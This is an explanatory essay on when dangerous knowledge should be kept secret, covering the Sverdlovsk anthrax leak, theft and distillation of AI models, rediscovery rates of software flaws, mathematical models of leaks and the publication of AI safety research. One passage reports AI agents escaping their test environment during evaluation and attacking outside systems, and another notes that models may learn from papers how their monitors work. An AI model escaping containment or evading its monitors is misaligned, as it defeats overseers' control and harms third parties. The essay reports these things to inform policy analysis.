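On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Local doctors did not know what they were treating, and some first diagnosed pneumonia. A pathologist, Faina Abramova, identified anthrax at an autopsy about eight days after the release. Officials then blamed contaminated meat. They organised vaccinations and gave out antibiotics, but told residents to avoid meat from unofficial sellers, although the spores had spread through the air.

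Antibiotics can prevent inhaled anthrax if people take them before they become ill, and many victims developed symptoms more than a week after the release. A prompt warning could therefore have saved some of them. It is impossible to say how many, because nobody has established how soon the laboratory's staff understood what had happened.

The false explanation lasted for 13 years, until President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local Communist Party leader in 1979, acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg hid tissue samples and notes. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had found the meat story plausible in the 1980s, was able to investigate in the city after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 he and his colleagues showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the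 laboratory on 2 April. Animals had died in villages further along the same line.

The delay also deprived doctors elsewhere of information. The Sverdlovsk records showed that people could fall ill up to six weeks after breathing in spores. American experts relied partly on those cases when they recommended 60 days of antibiotics after exposure, and officials followed that advice after the anthrax letters of 2001. If the letters had been sent before the Soviet Union collapsed, doctors would have had much less evidence about how long to treat people.

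### A lead that has already gone

American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did, partly because they did not know how much spies had taken. An AI company could make the same mistake. If it believes it is a year ahead, it might plan to spend six months on safety tests or on helping defenders prepare. If a rival already has the same ability, the plan depends on time the company does not have.

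The best-documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. For about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted them to another format and uploaded them to a personal account. While still employed at Google, he founded a company in China. A colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he would seem to be at work while he was abroad. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

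In early 2023, according to *The New York Times*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an employee forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. Executives told the staff that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they thought the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion when the newspaper reported it in July 2024.

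Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although American companies' terms restrict using it to build competing models. Even perfect security around the model weights would not prevent distillation, because it requires only the model's answers.

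Sources disagree about how much distillation has reduced the American lead. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

No AI company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of one of its leading models. That is weak evidence that none has, since a careful thief leaves few traces. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. They defined five security levels by the attacker that each would probably stop:

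| Security level | Attacker it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

A state with a strong hacking programme could therefore probably take the weights from a company at level 3. RAND thought no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years of work and help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said its new standard was not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company.

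Isolated computers can also contain flaws that their owners don't know about. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating used a previously unknown flaw to escape their test environment, then attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, mentions the incident. An intruder could also use an unknown flaw to get into an isolated computer.

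A lead can also disappear because other developers catch up. In April 2026, Anthropic gave partners its flaw-finding model, Mythos Preview. Four months later, a Chinese developer released GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete attack programs in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported this, so defenders could adjust. A company or government that never checks whether others have caught up may keep withholding something from defenders after attackers have it.

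### How often do outsiders find the same flaw?

The holder of a secret usually cannot tell whether somebody else has discovered it independently. The best measurements of how often this happens come from software flaws, because software makers keep dated records of who reported what. Two 2017 studies found very different rates.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND obtained data on more than 200 flaws that a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. According to Federal Times (2017), 40% of them were still unknown to the public. Ablon and Bogart estimated that about 5.7% of the flaws became public each year because someone else had found them. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. If the annual rate stayed constant, a flaw that an agency kept secret for five years would have about a one-in-four chance of becoming public in this way.

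In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often two different parties reported the same software flaw before the software's maker published a fix. Of the 2,679 flaws they studied, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that figure rests on two duplicates among 57 flaws. Their first version gave higher rates for the two browsers, partly because it included duplicates generated by Google's automatic testing. They checked the records by hand and published a correction within three months.

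| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207 from one private collection | 2,679 from the records of four software projects |
| What counts as rediscovery | A flaw in the collection becomes public through someone else | Two parties report the same flaw before a fix is public |
| Rate after three months | Under 1% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate after a year | 5.7% | 10.8% to 21.9%, leaving out OpenSSL |

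Much of the gap probably exists because the studies examined different kinds of flaw. RAND's flaws were ones that skilled people had chosen for use in attacks, and about 60% were in software whose code is not public. Chrome, Android and Firefox have public code, and their makers pay outsiders to report flaws, so many people examine the same parts of the code and often find the same mistakes. RAND also counted a flaw as rediscovered only when it became public, so it would have missed cases where a criminal or another spy agency found the same flaw and said nothing.

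The rediscovery rate also depends on the period chosen, as the two teams acknowledged in their joint Black Hat slides, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. But the two studies' rates still differ widely over the same three months.

RAND's figure may be closer to the truth for a government's collection. RAND thought its flaws resembled what a sophisticated state might hold, and Herr and colleagues declined to apply their own rates to the NSA. They noted that somebody else had already used one of the five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' release, and that the software's maker had patched it, but five flaws are too few for an estimate. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the security company Exodus,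 disputed RAND's figure for how long flaws last and put the average nearer one year.

Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one. People also have little reason to report a flaw after somebody has fixed it.

How often others rediscover a flaw affects whether governments should keep it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose a flaw the NSA holds. If flaws were rediscovered as often as Android's, officials would have much more reason to tell the software's maker.

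### Rediscovery since AI began finding flaws

These estimates date from when people did most of the searching, with help from simpler tools. Lbath and colleagues point out that software makers are usually given 90 days to fix a flaw on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. From January to October 2026, public databases recorded 89,749 new flaws, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of people and organisations credited with finding them rose 2.6-fold.

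The newer evidence on duplicates is less systematic but points to much higher rates. A developer of Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws had more than one reporter (Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). In a similar case, the organisers of a hacking contest in May 2026 turned away one researcher's Firefox entry. He then reported his flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, and the fix invalidated other contestants' entries (Security Point Break, 2026).

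Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* goes further and tells anyone who found a flaw with AI to treat it as public. In the developers' experience, several researchers find such flaws at once, "often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had already called for such a rule in a message quoted by Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*. The duplicates likely occur because many people ask the same few models similar questions. Even though these people work separately, their discoveries are not as independent as those of two human experts might be.

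Experiments suggest that cheap models can repeat many of these discoveries. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 flaws that their company's AI system had found and asked ten small or inexpensive models to find them again. The best model found 65 (68%) in four attempts. The researchers told the models which files to examine, so the rate would probably be lower in a search of a whole program. An earlier test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), also supplied the file but used six flaws linked to Anthropic's restricted model. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.

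Part of the difference may come from the programming language. The second test used low-level code in C, and the cheap models in *HoF-Bench* also did worst on C. Their best result in C was 62% of the flaws, compared with 100% in JavaScript. A flaw that a leading model finds in difficult code may therefore stay secret longer than one in an ordinary web application.

More rediscovery has not yet led to a visible rise in attacks. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI in the first half of 2026. CyberScoop reports that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for other flaws. Lbath and colleagues also find that the time between a flaw's publication and the first recorded attacks has not shortened. They cannot tell whether defenders are keeping up or attackers are not yet using AI on a large scale.

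Many known flaws remain unfixed. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software by 2 November and knew of fixes for 629. Some of the other reports may be false alarms, because Anthropic sent more than half of the total without an outside check. The rest are real flaws, kept secret between Anthropic and volunteers who may have no time to fix them. The longer they remain unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find them.

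Some projects have already reduced what they keep private. The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, announced on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that from 26 October 2026 people should report flaws of low or medium severity in public and only more serious ones in private. Linux developers publish the fix for a flaw found with AI but ask the finder to keep any working demonstration of an attack private. One reason to keep some coordination, according to Bagnall, is that AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a published fix, so it matters more that everyone installs the fix at the same time.

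### The reply on behalf of secrecy

A list of failed secrets is a biased sample because it leaves out the secrets that were kept. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read messages that Germany had encrypted with its Enigma machines, and the public learned the full story only in the 1970s. A critic judging wartime secrecy in 1960 would have known about Klaus Fuchs's atomic espionage but almost nothing about the codebreaking.

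A secret also doesn't have to last forever. The Allies needed to hide the location of the Normandy landings only until the summer of 1944. Likewise, the weakness in DNA screening had to stay secret only until companies had updated their software.

American officials defended EternalBlue on similar grounds. One former NSA employee told the reporters that the intelligence it produced was "unreal". Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the agency's deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Keith Alexander, a former director, said that the agency reported about 90% of the flaws it discovered. When the theft became known, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix a month before the Shadow Brokers released the tool. Outsiders cannot check how valuable the intelligence was, so they cannot show that keeping the flaw secret did the United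 States more harm than good.

These replies are strongest when someone uses the time to reduce the harm from the secret's eventual failure. The DNA companies were repairing their software while the weakness stayed secret. For most of the years the NSA used EternalBlue, nobody was fixing the flaw in Windows, because the agency had not told Microsoft, the only company that could. The Daily Herald quotes critics who thought the government was lucky that the Shadow Brokers had not released the tool before Microsoft had a fix. The agency benefited from the secret, but much of the harm fell on hospitals and companies abroad that had no say in keeping it.

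## How should a cost-benefit analysis count the risk of a leak?

Members of an online forum about AI risk have discussed this case. A government official is thinking of spending millions of dollars on a research centre for AI safety and asks an outside expert for advice. The official accepts that the work might produce ideas for making AI more capable, but plans to keep the results confidential. The expert could approve, reasoning that the centre can decide not to release anything dangerous. Or she could object that the centre will probably be worse than AI companies at keeping secrets.

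Secret research sometimes leaks, but the argument for approval compares publishing a dangerous by-product with keeping it perfectly secret. The official has three options: not doing the work, doing it in secret with some chance of a leak, and doing it and publishing the results. If the work is never done, there is nothing to steal, so the benefits of a secret project have to justify the risk of theft as well as the money spent.

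A simple model, with round numbers in place of measurements, illustrates how large that risk can be and what it depends on.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that n people know a secret and that each has a probability p of leaking it in any given year. The chance that all of them keep quiet is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the yearly chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 200 insiders and a p of 0.1%, the chance of a leak is about 18% in one year and 45% over three years, even though each insider is 99.9% likely to keep the secret in any given year.

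People who leave still know the secret, so n should include them. If 30 of the 200 leave each year and new staff replace them, the chance of a leak over three years rises from 45% to about 52%.

The formula assumes that insiders leak independently of each other. If a scandal makes several of them talk in the same year, the extra leaks add little, and the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives for the same p. The possibility of a break-in from outside makes the risk higher than the formula gives, because a thief who copies the central server gets everything however few people work there. If the yearly chance of such a theft is 5%, the total risk is about 22% a year with 200 insiders and 7% with 20, and cutting the staff further cannot bring it below 5%.

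Spying is harder to model than carelessness because a spy agency chooses whom to approach. It looks for an employee who is in debt, resentful or sympathetic to its cause, and if that person refuses, it can try another. Four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos. The right value of p therefore depends on how much outsiders want the secret, and it may rise once they learn that the secret exists.

### Grimes's attempt to measure p

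To test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could stay hidden, Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three secrets that came out: the NSA surveillance programme PRISM, which Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, then calculated what p would have to be.

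Grimes estimated the chance of a leak at about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. With 200 insiders, these rates give a yearly risk between 0.08% and 4.8%. The 0.1% per person per year in the example above is about four times his highest estimate.

The range of rates is too wide to plan with. A group that wants less than a 5% chance of discovery over five years could have about 2,500 members at the lowest rate but only about 42 at the highest.

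The philosopher Kurtis Hagen gives the fullest critique in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He objects that Grimes studied only secrets that failed, and that nobody can count the ones that held, so p could be too high. Grimes also made p too low by treating all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders, although far fewer probably knew about PRISM. Hagen adds that the cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, described their study in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret.

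Readers of the journal also found a mathematical mistake in Grimes's formula. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that the formula failed when the number of insiders changed over time, because the probability that a secret had already leaked could then fall as the years passed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula and noted that his main results still stood because they assumed a group of constant size. Another reader thought three estimates, one of them more than 50 times the others, could not support any general value of p, but the journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

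An analyst can avoid part of the headcount problem by estimating the chance that the whole group leaks a secret, rather than the chance that each person does. PRISM stayed secret for six years, which under Grimes's assumption implies that the group had about a 12% chance of leaking it each year. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the estimate for each person rises a hundredfold, but the group's 12% stays the same. The group figure for Tuskegee, which lasted 25 years, is about 3%. An analyst could start from rates like these, though they still come only from secrets that leaked.

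A more serious limitation for security is that Grimes counted only secrets that insiders made public. His cases include no covert thefts, such as someone copying a file for a foreign government, and a laboratory that guards a dangerous result should worry most about these. His insiders also had a moral reason to talk, because their employers were doing something wrong. That reason may be weaker in a laboratory whose staff believe the secret protects people.

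Grimes later applied the model again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, where he describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that next year's risk of a leak is the same however long the secret has lasted. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but a laboratory's security may improve with practice or decline as people get bored with the rules.

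### What a leak adds if others are looking

A leak does less harm if attackers would soon have found the result themselves. To include this, let λ be the yearly rate of leaks and ρ the yearly rate at which attackers rediscover the result. The laboratory of 200 people has a λ of about 0.2. (A rate of 0.2 a year gives an 18% chance within one year.)

Suppose that defences against the result will take T years. The chance that attackers hold it by then *only* because of the secret work is:

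e^(−ρT) × (1 − e^(−λT))

The first part is the chance that attackers haven't found the result on their own, and the second is the chance that it has leaked. With T at three years, λ at 0.2 and ρ at 0.1, the two parts are 74% and 45%, so the secret work adds about 33 percentage points of risk. If ρ is 0.5, it adds only about 10.

If other laboratories would soon make the same discovery, the work is less dangerous to do, but keeping it confidential is also less useful. An official therefore cannot argue both that a leak would hardly matter because other laboratories are close behind and that secrecy will protect the public for years.

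The formula also leaves out how much earlier attackers get the secret because of a leak. If the secret leaks in the first year and attackers would have found it in the second, the formula counts no added risk, although they had it a year early. It is often better to count the extra time that attackers have the secret.

### Years of exposure

Call the time during which attackers have the result and defenders are not ready the *exposure*. If the laboratory publishes, attackers have the result immediately and the exposure is T_p, the number of years defenders then need. Secrecy usually makes defenders slower, because fewer people can work on the problem. If they need T_s years in secret, the average exposure is:

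T_s − (1 − e^(−μT_s)) / μ, where μ = λ + ρ

The fraction is the average time that attackers lack the result before defences are ready. Secrecy therefore gives less exposure than publication if it keeps the result from attackers for longer than it delays defenders.

Suppose defenders need one year if the result is published but three years if it is kept secret. If μ is 0.2, secrecy keeps the result from attackers for an average of 2.26 years. The exposure is then 0.74 years, compared with one year under publication, so secrecy is better. If μ is 0.4, secrecy keeps the result from attackers for an average of 1.75 years. The exposure rises to 1.25 years, so publication is better. The break-even point is a μ of about 0.29.

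The table adds the option of not doing the work, on the assumption that defences would then take six years because defenders would have to start without the research.

| Option | Nobody else is looking (ρ = 0) | Slow rediscovery (ρ = 0.08) | Faster rediscovery (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not doing the work | 0 years | 1.23 years | 2.51 years |
| Secret work, 200 insiders | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.25 |
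| Secret work, 20 insiders | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Publishing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If nobody else is looking for the result, the safest choice is not to do the work, because attackers will never get it. If others are looking, not doing the work can be the worst choice, because it leaves defenders unprepared when somebody else succeeds. The laboratory with 200 insiders does better than both publishing and not doing the work only in the middle column, where it beats publishing by less than two weeks. A team of 20 does much better, if it can build the defences just as fast.

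Observed rediscovery rates fall on both sides of the break-even point. The 5.7% a year that RAND found for one collection of software flaws would still narrowly favour secrecy for the 200-person laboratory. The 22% rate found for Android flaws would favour publication. Neither figure is much help in estimating how soon a rival would rediscover an idea in AI safety research.

The harm done by a year of exposure also varies. Publication gives the result to every attacker in the world, while a spy may give it to one government that does not want to use it. If each year after a theft does a tenth as much harm as a year after publication, secrecy is the better choice in the example even if the theft happens on the first day, because three years of exposure then count as 0.3 of a year. But a secret theft can do more harm than publication if defenders do not know to look for an attack.

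### When no defence is coming

Some results, such as bomb designs, have no defence that secrecy could delay. T_p and T_s are then equal, and secrecy reduces exposure however often secrets leak, unless they leak instantly.

Over a long period, the time gained approaches 1/μ. Even a badly kept secret, with a μ of 0.4, keeps the design from attackers for two and a half years on average. The formula leaves out guards, background checks and the public's inability to examine its government's policy, and the delay may not be long enough to justify them. But because secrecy delays attackers and publishing a bomb design doesn't help defenders, the case for publishing has to rest on the harm secrecy does.

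The result is different for a fixable weakness that nobody outside the laboratory knows about. Publishing it would start work on a defence, while keeping it secret would leave people exposed indefinitely.

### The unilateralist's curse

In the model so far, one group decides whether to publish. In practice, several laboratories may have the same result, or several members of one laboratory may be able to release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes release too likely even if everyone has good intentions.

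They imagine a group in which each person estimates the value of releasing something and releases it if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose release would do harm, with a true value of −1, and a typical error (one standard deviation) is also 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking that release would do good. One such person is enough, so the chance of a mistaken release is:

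| People able to release it | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

One of their examples is the release of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-19th century the country had hardly any wild rabbits, though many people could have released them. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they "could do little harm", and rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

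The curse also affects p, because some insiders leak for reasons of conscience. Suppose a secret is so dangerous that only about one person in 740 would misjudge the value of releasing it. If 200 insiders judge independently, the chance that at least one of them misjudges it is still about 24%. Careful vetting may not reduce this much, since the person is honest but mistaken.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They can share evidence and discuss the decision, although sharing can itself spread a dangerous result. Alternatively, each person can require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, instead of zero.

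People can also defer to the group without changing their minds. They might obey an existing institution, hold a vote or, if they cannot safely talk to each other, imagine how a vote would go. If the five people in the table decided by majority vote, they would approve the harmful release about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance of release when anyone can act alone. They would still approve a release with a true value of +1 about 97% of the time.

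People who defy a group are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access presumably disagreed with leaking them. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that unilateral action usually does more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this may have been true in the past, when people deferred too much to authority. But they suspect that unilateral action looks better than it was because its successes are memorable, and they suggest that the vote might include outsiders, who could have supported Ellsberg.

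Whether to include outsiders matters a great deal in dual-use research. A vote among virologists who can make a dangerous virus leaves out colleagues who decided never to learn how and the public that would suffer from an outbreak. The principle reduces the curse only if the group's judgement is reasonably good, because if everyone in a field underestimates the same danger, they will vote to approve the dangerous research.

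### What cannot be undone

Since nobody can take back a published result, waiting has a value that a comparison of average outcomes leaves out.

Suppose publishing a result has an 80% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 units and a 20% chance of letting attackers cause a loss of 30. Publishing now is worth 2 units on average. If a year of study would show whether the result is dangerous, the laboratory could instead wait and publish only if it is safe. Even if the delay reduces the benefit from 10 units to 8, waiting is worth 6.4 on average. If a dangerous result has an 18% chance of leaking during the year, waiting is worth about 5.3, still much more than publishing immediately.

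The gain from waiting comes entirely from what the laboratory learns. If it waits a year, learns nothing and publishes anyway, the average value falls to 0.4. Someone who asks for a delay should therefore be able to name the test or outside review that might change the decision, and say when it will finish.

Delay can also do irreversible harm, as waiting a year to release the coronavirus genome would have done. Irreversibility favours secrecy only while the harm from waiting is small compared with the harm disclosure might do.

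The risk from publishing information also lasts much longer than the risk from an experiment. A laboratory can destroy a virus when the project ends, but other people can use the paper describing it for as long as copies exist. If the chance of misuse were a constant 0.1% a year, it would add up to about 5% over 50 years. The yearly chance may well increase as laboratory skills become more common.

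### What three published analyses did with information risk

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and gave an example of the calculation they thought officials should make before lifting it.

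American high-containment laboratories had reported four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year. Models put the chance that one infection with a contagious flu virus would spread widely at 5% to 60%. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does such work. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated an average toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. (The paper gives 2 million deaths for the mildest pandemic, but its own inputs imply about 17 million, which fits the final estimate better.)

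This calculation covers only accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby also wanted experts to estimate the chance that somebody would recreate a virus from published methods, a possibility they said many scientists dismissed "out of hand". They did not attempt to make this estimate themselves, but stressed that it must cover the future as well as the present, because published knowledge remains available forever.

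They also had a useful rule for counting benefits. Money spent on these experiments cannot pay for other flu research, so an analysis should count only what the experiments achieve beyond the best alternative use of the money. The same rule applies to the AI safety centre, whose benefit is what it would achieve beyond safety research that is less likely to produce dangerous by-products.

Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had made one of the contagious H5N1 viruses, used the same method and reached a far lower estimate. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he pointed out that none of the four infections involved a virus, then lowered the risk of infection to account for his laboratory's safeguards. He divided it by 10 for sealed cabinets and training, and reduced it further for vaccination and antiviral drugs. He also divided the chance of onward spread by 100 for vaccines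 and drugs, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because the viruses were adapted to ferrets. He concluded that a laboratory infection would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factors of 10 and 100 arbitrary. Multiplying them also assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but one mistake can defeat several at once. In three then-recent incidents, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent dangerous material to other laboratories, believing it was harmless. Vaccinating and quarantining the CDC workers would not have protected anyone at the receiving laboratories. Estimates of leak risk can go wrong in the same way, because an employee with full access may get past the locks, encryption and guards all at once.

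The reply also explains that a clean record proves little. If something has never happened in a given number of years, its true yearly rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number. A laboratory that has gone ten years without a theft can therefore rule out only rates above roughly 30% a year, assuming it would have noticed a theft.

The government paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for a full assessment of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The firm's project leader summarised it for the government's biosecurity advisers in January 2016. Casagrande (2016) explained in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the firm measured how much the modified viruses changed the risk, compared with research on the natural ones. Research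 on natural viruses is the right baseline for a leak too, because the comparison then counts only the risk the work adds.

Gryphon calculated the risk of accidents in numbers, but its assessment of deliberate harm was only "semi-quantitative". Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) lists the misuse of information as a separate part of the assessment, alongside attacks on laboratories. Separating them was sensible, since guarding a laboratory doesn't stop people from misusing information they have read. But Gryphon described the benefits in words, so nobody could add up the assessments of accidents, deliberate harm and benefits. The accident figures in such a report can easily get the most attention simply because they are the most precise.

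In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2023) asked more broadly whether faster science does more good than harm if it also helps people engineer deadly viruses sooner. He estimated that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his model, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harm unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of people each year (roughly 12 million at today's population) or could end civilisation.

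To estimate the danger, Clancy used a tournament in which 170 people debated and forecast catastrophic risks. About half were experts, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 4%, and the median expert put it at about 10%. Both groups' forecasts implied far fewer deaths than the 0.15% threshold.

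Counting the risk of extinction can change the answer. Clancy calculated that the experts' estimate of the yearly extinction risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. If the experts are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, then in one version of his model, speeding up science is not worth the risk. With the superforecasters' numbers, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the same conclusion to hold. He leans towards the superforecasters, but he shows that the answer depends on which group is right.

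Clancy has no separate estimate for leaks, because he studied science as a whole. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to separate secret science from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade". If secrecy lasts five years on average, μ is 0.2, and secrecy narrowly beats publication in the example above. Von Neumann thought five years was too short to solve the problem, but Clancy replies that a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform society.

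### What an analyst should state

The expert advising the government official does not need exact rates, but she should state the ones she is using. For leaks, she should give separate estimates for insiders, outside theft and accidental release, because different measures reduce each. For rediscovery, she should name the groups working on similar problems. A range is better than a single figure, particularly since Grimes's estimates differ by a factor of 60.

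The analyst should also state how long the information is meant to stay secret, because a centre that can keep a secret for two years may have no chance of keeping it for twenty. "Confidential" might mean until a defence is ready, until all the staff have retired, or forever.

The official should then say who would bear the harm. In 2018 Uber settled a lawsuit over driverless-car technology allegedly stolen from a Google sister company for shares worth about $245 million. A company that can recover its losses in court may reasonably spend less on security. Nobody could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and most of them would have had no say in the research. If the official counts only losses to the government, the centre will look safer than it is.

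Most usefully, she can find the input that would reverse her advice. In the example with 200 insiders, secrecy beats publication only if rediscovery stays below about 9% a year. The time needed to build defences matters even more. Halving μ, the combined rate of leaks and rediscovery, from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the exposure from 1.25 years to 0.74, while shortening the secret defence work from three years to two instead reduces it to 0.62.

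Telling more people can therefore be worthwhile. Suppose ρ is 0.1 and the centre brings in 100 outside specialists who are as likely to leak as its own staff. The leak rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3. If the specialists help finish the defences in two years instead of three, the average exposure still falls from 1.02 years to 0.62.

The official's plan, as described, includes confidentiality but no work on defences. If the centre keeps a fixable weakness secret and nobody produces a defence for ten years, even a μ of 0.05 gives an average exposure of about 2.1 years, twice that of publication in the example. Before approving the plan, the expert should ask who will work on defences against the centre's dangerous by-products, and when they will learn about those by-products.

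## Should AI safety research be published?

An AI safety centre like the one in the example could produce several kinds of result, each needing different advice from the expert. The table sorts them by what other people would get if the centre published the work or somebody leaked it.

| Result | Who gains most | Main danger | What to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a model is unsafe | Users, regulators and other developers | Attackers may copy the failure | The finding at once; a usable attack only after the developer has had time to respond |
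| A method that only makes models safer | All developers and their users | Attackers may learn to get past a safeguard | Nearly everything |
| A method that also makes models more capable | Developers, especially those who are behind | Careless developers catch up | Depends on the size of each effect |
| A test with hazardous questions | People who test models | The questions point to dangerous knowledge | The design and the scores, without the questions |
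| Model weights | Anyone who cannot afford to train such a model | Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the file | Weak models freely; models that could help cause mass harm much less |

The last column is only a starting point, because one paper often contains several kinds of result. A report that a model is unsafe, for example, may include a test question that nobody should publish.

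Companies also have their own reasons for withholding safety research. Publishing evidence that a model deceives its users helps other developers look for the same fault, but it may drive away customers and attract regulators. A company that withholds the evidence may be protecting itself more than the public, as the Atomic Energy Commission was when it hid the plutonium injections.

Publishing AI safety research carries an unusual risk because developers train models on text from the internet. A future model may learn from a paper how its monitors work, or do well on a published test because the questions were in its training data. Researchers therefore sometimes have a reason to restrict details that no human attacker would want.

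### How the field became more cautious

AI researchers used to publish most of their work. Bostrom questioned this practice in a paper on openness in AI development (circulated in 2016, published in a journal in 2017). According to *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), he thought openness about strategic information, such as a developer's goals and forecasts, would probably do good in both the short and the long run. Openness about technical information would do good at first but might later intensify a race between developers. A developer whose rivals have all its methods cannot easily pause to make a system safer.

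Krakovna suggested dividing the technical information too. Developers could publish the code that defines a system's goal, so that outsiders could judge it, and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving that goal. This division does not fit today's language models well, because their behaviour comes from training and no separate piece of code defines their goals.

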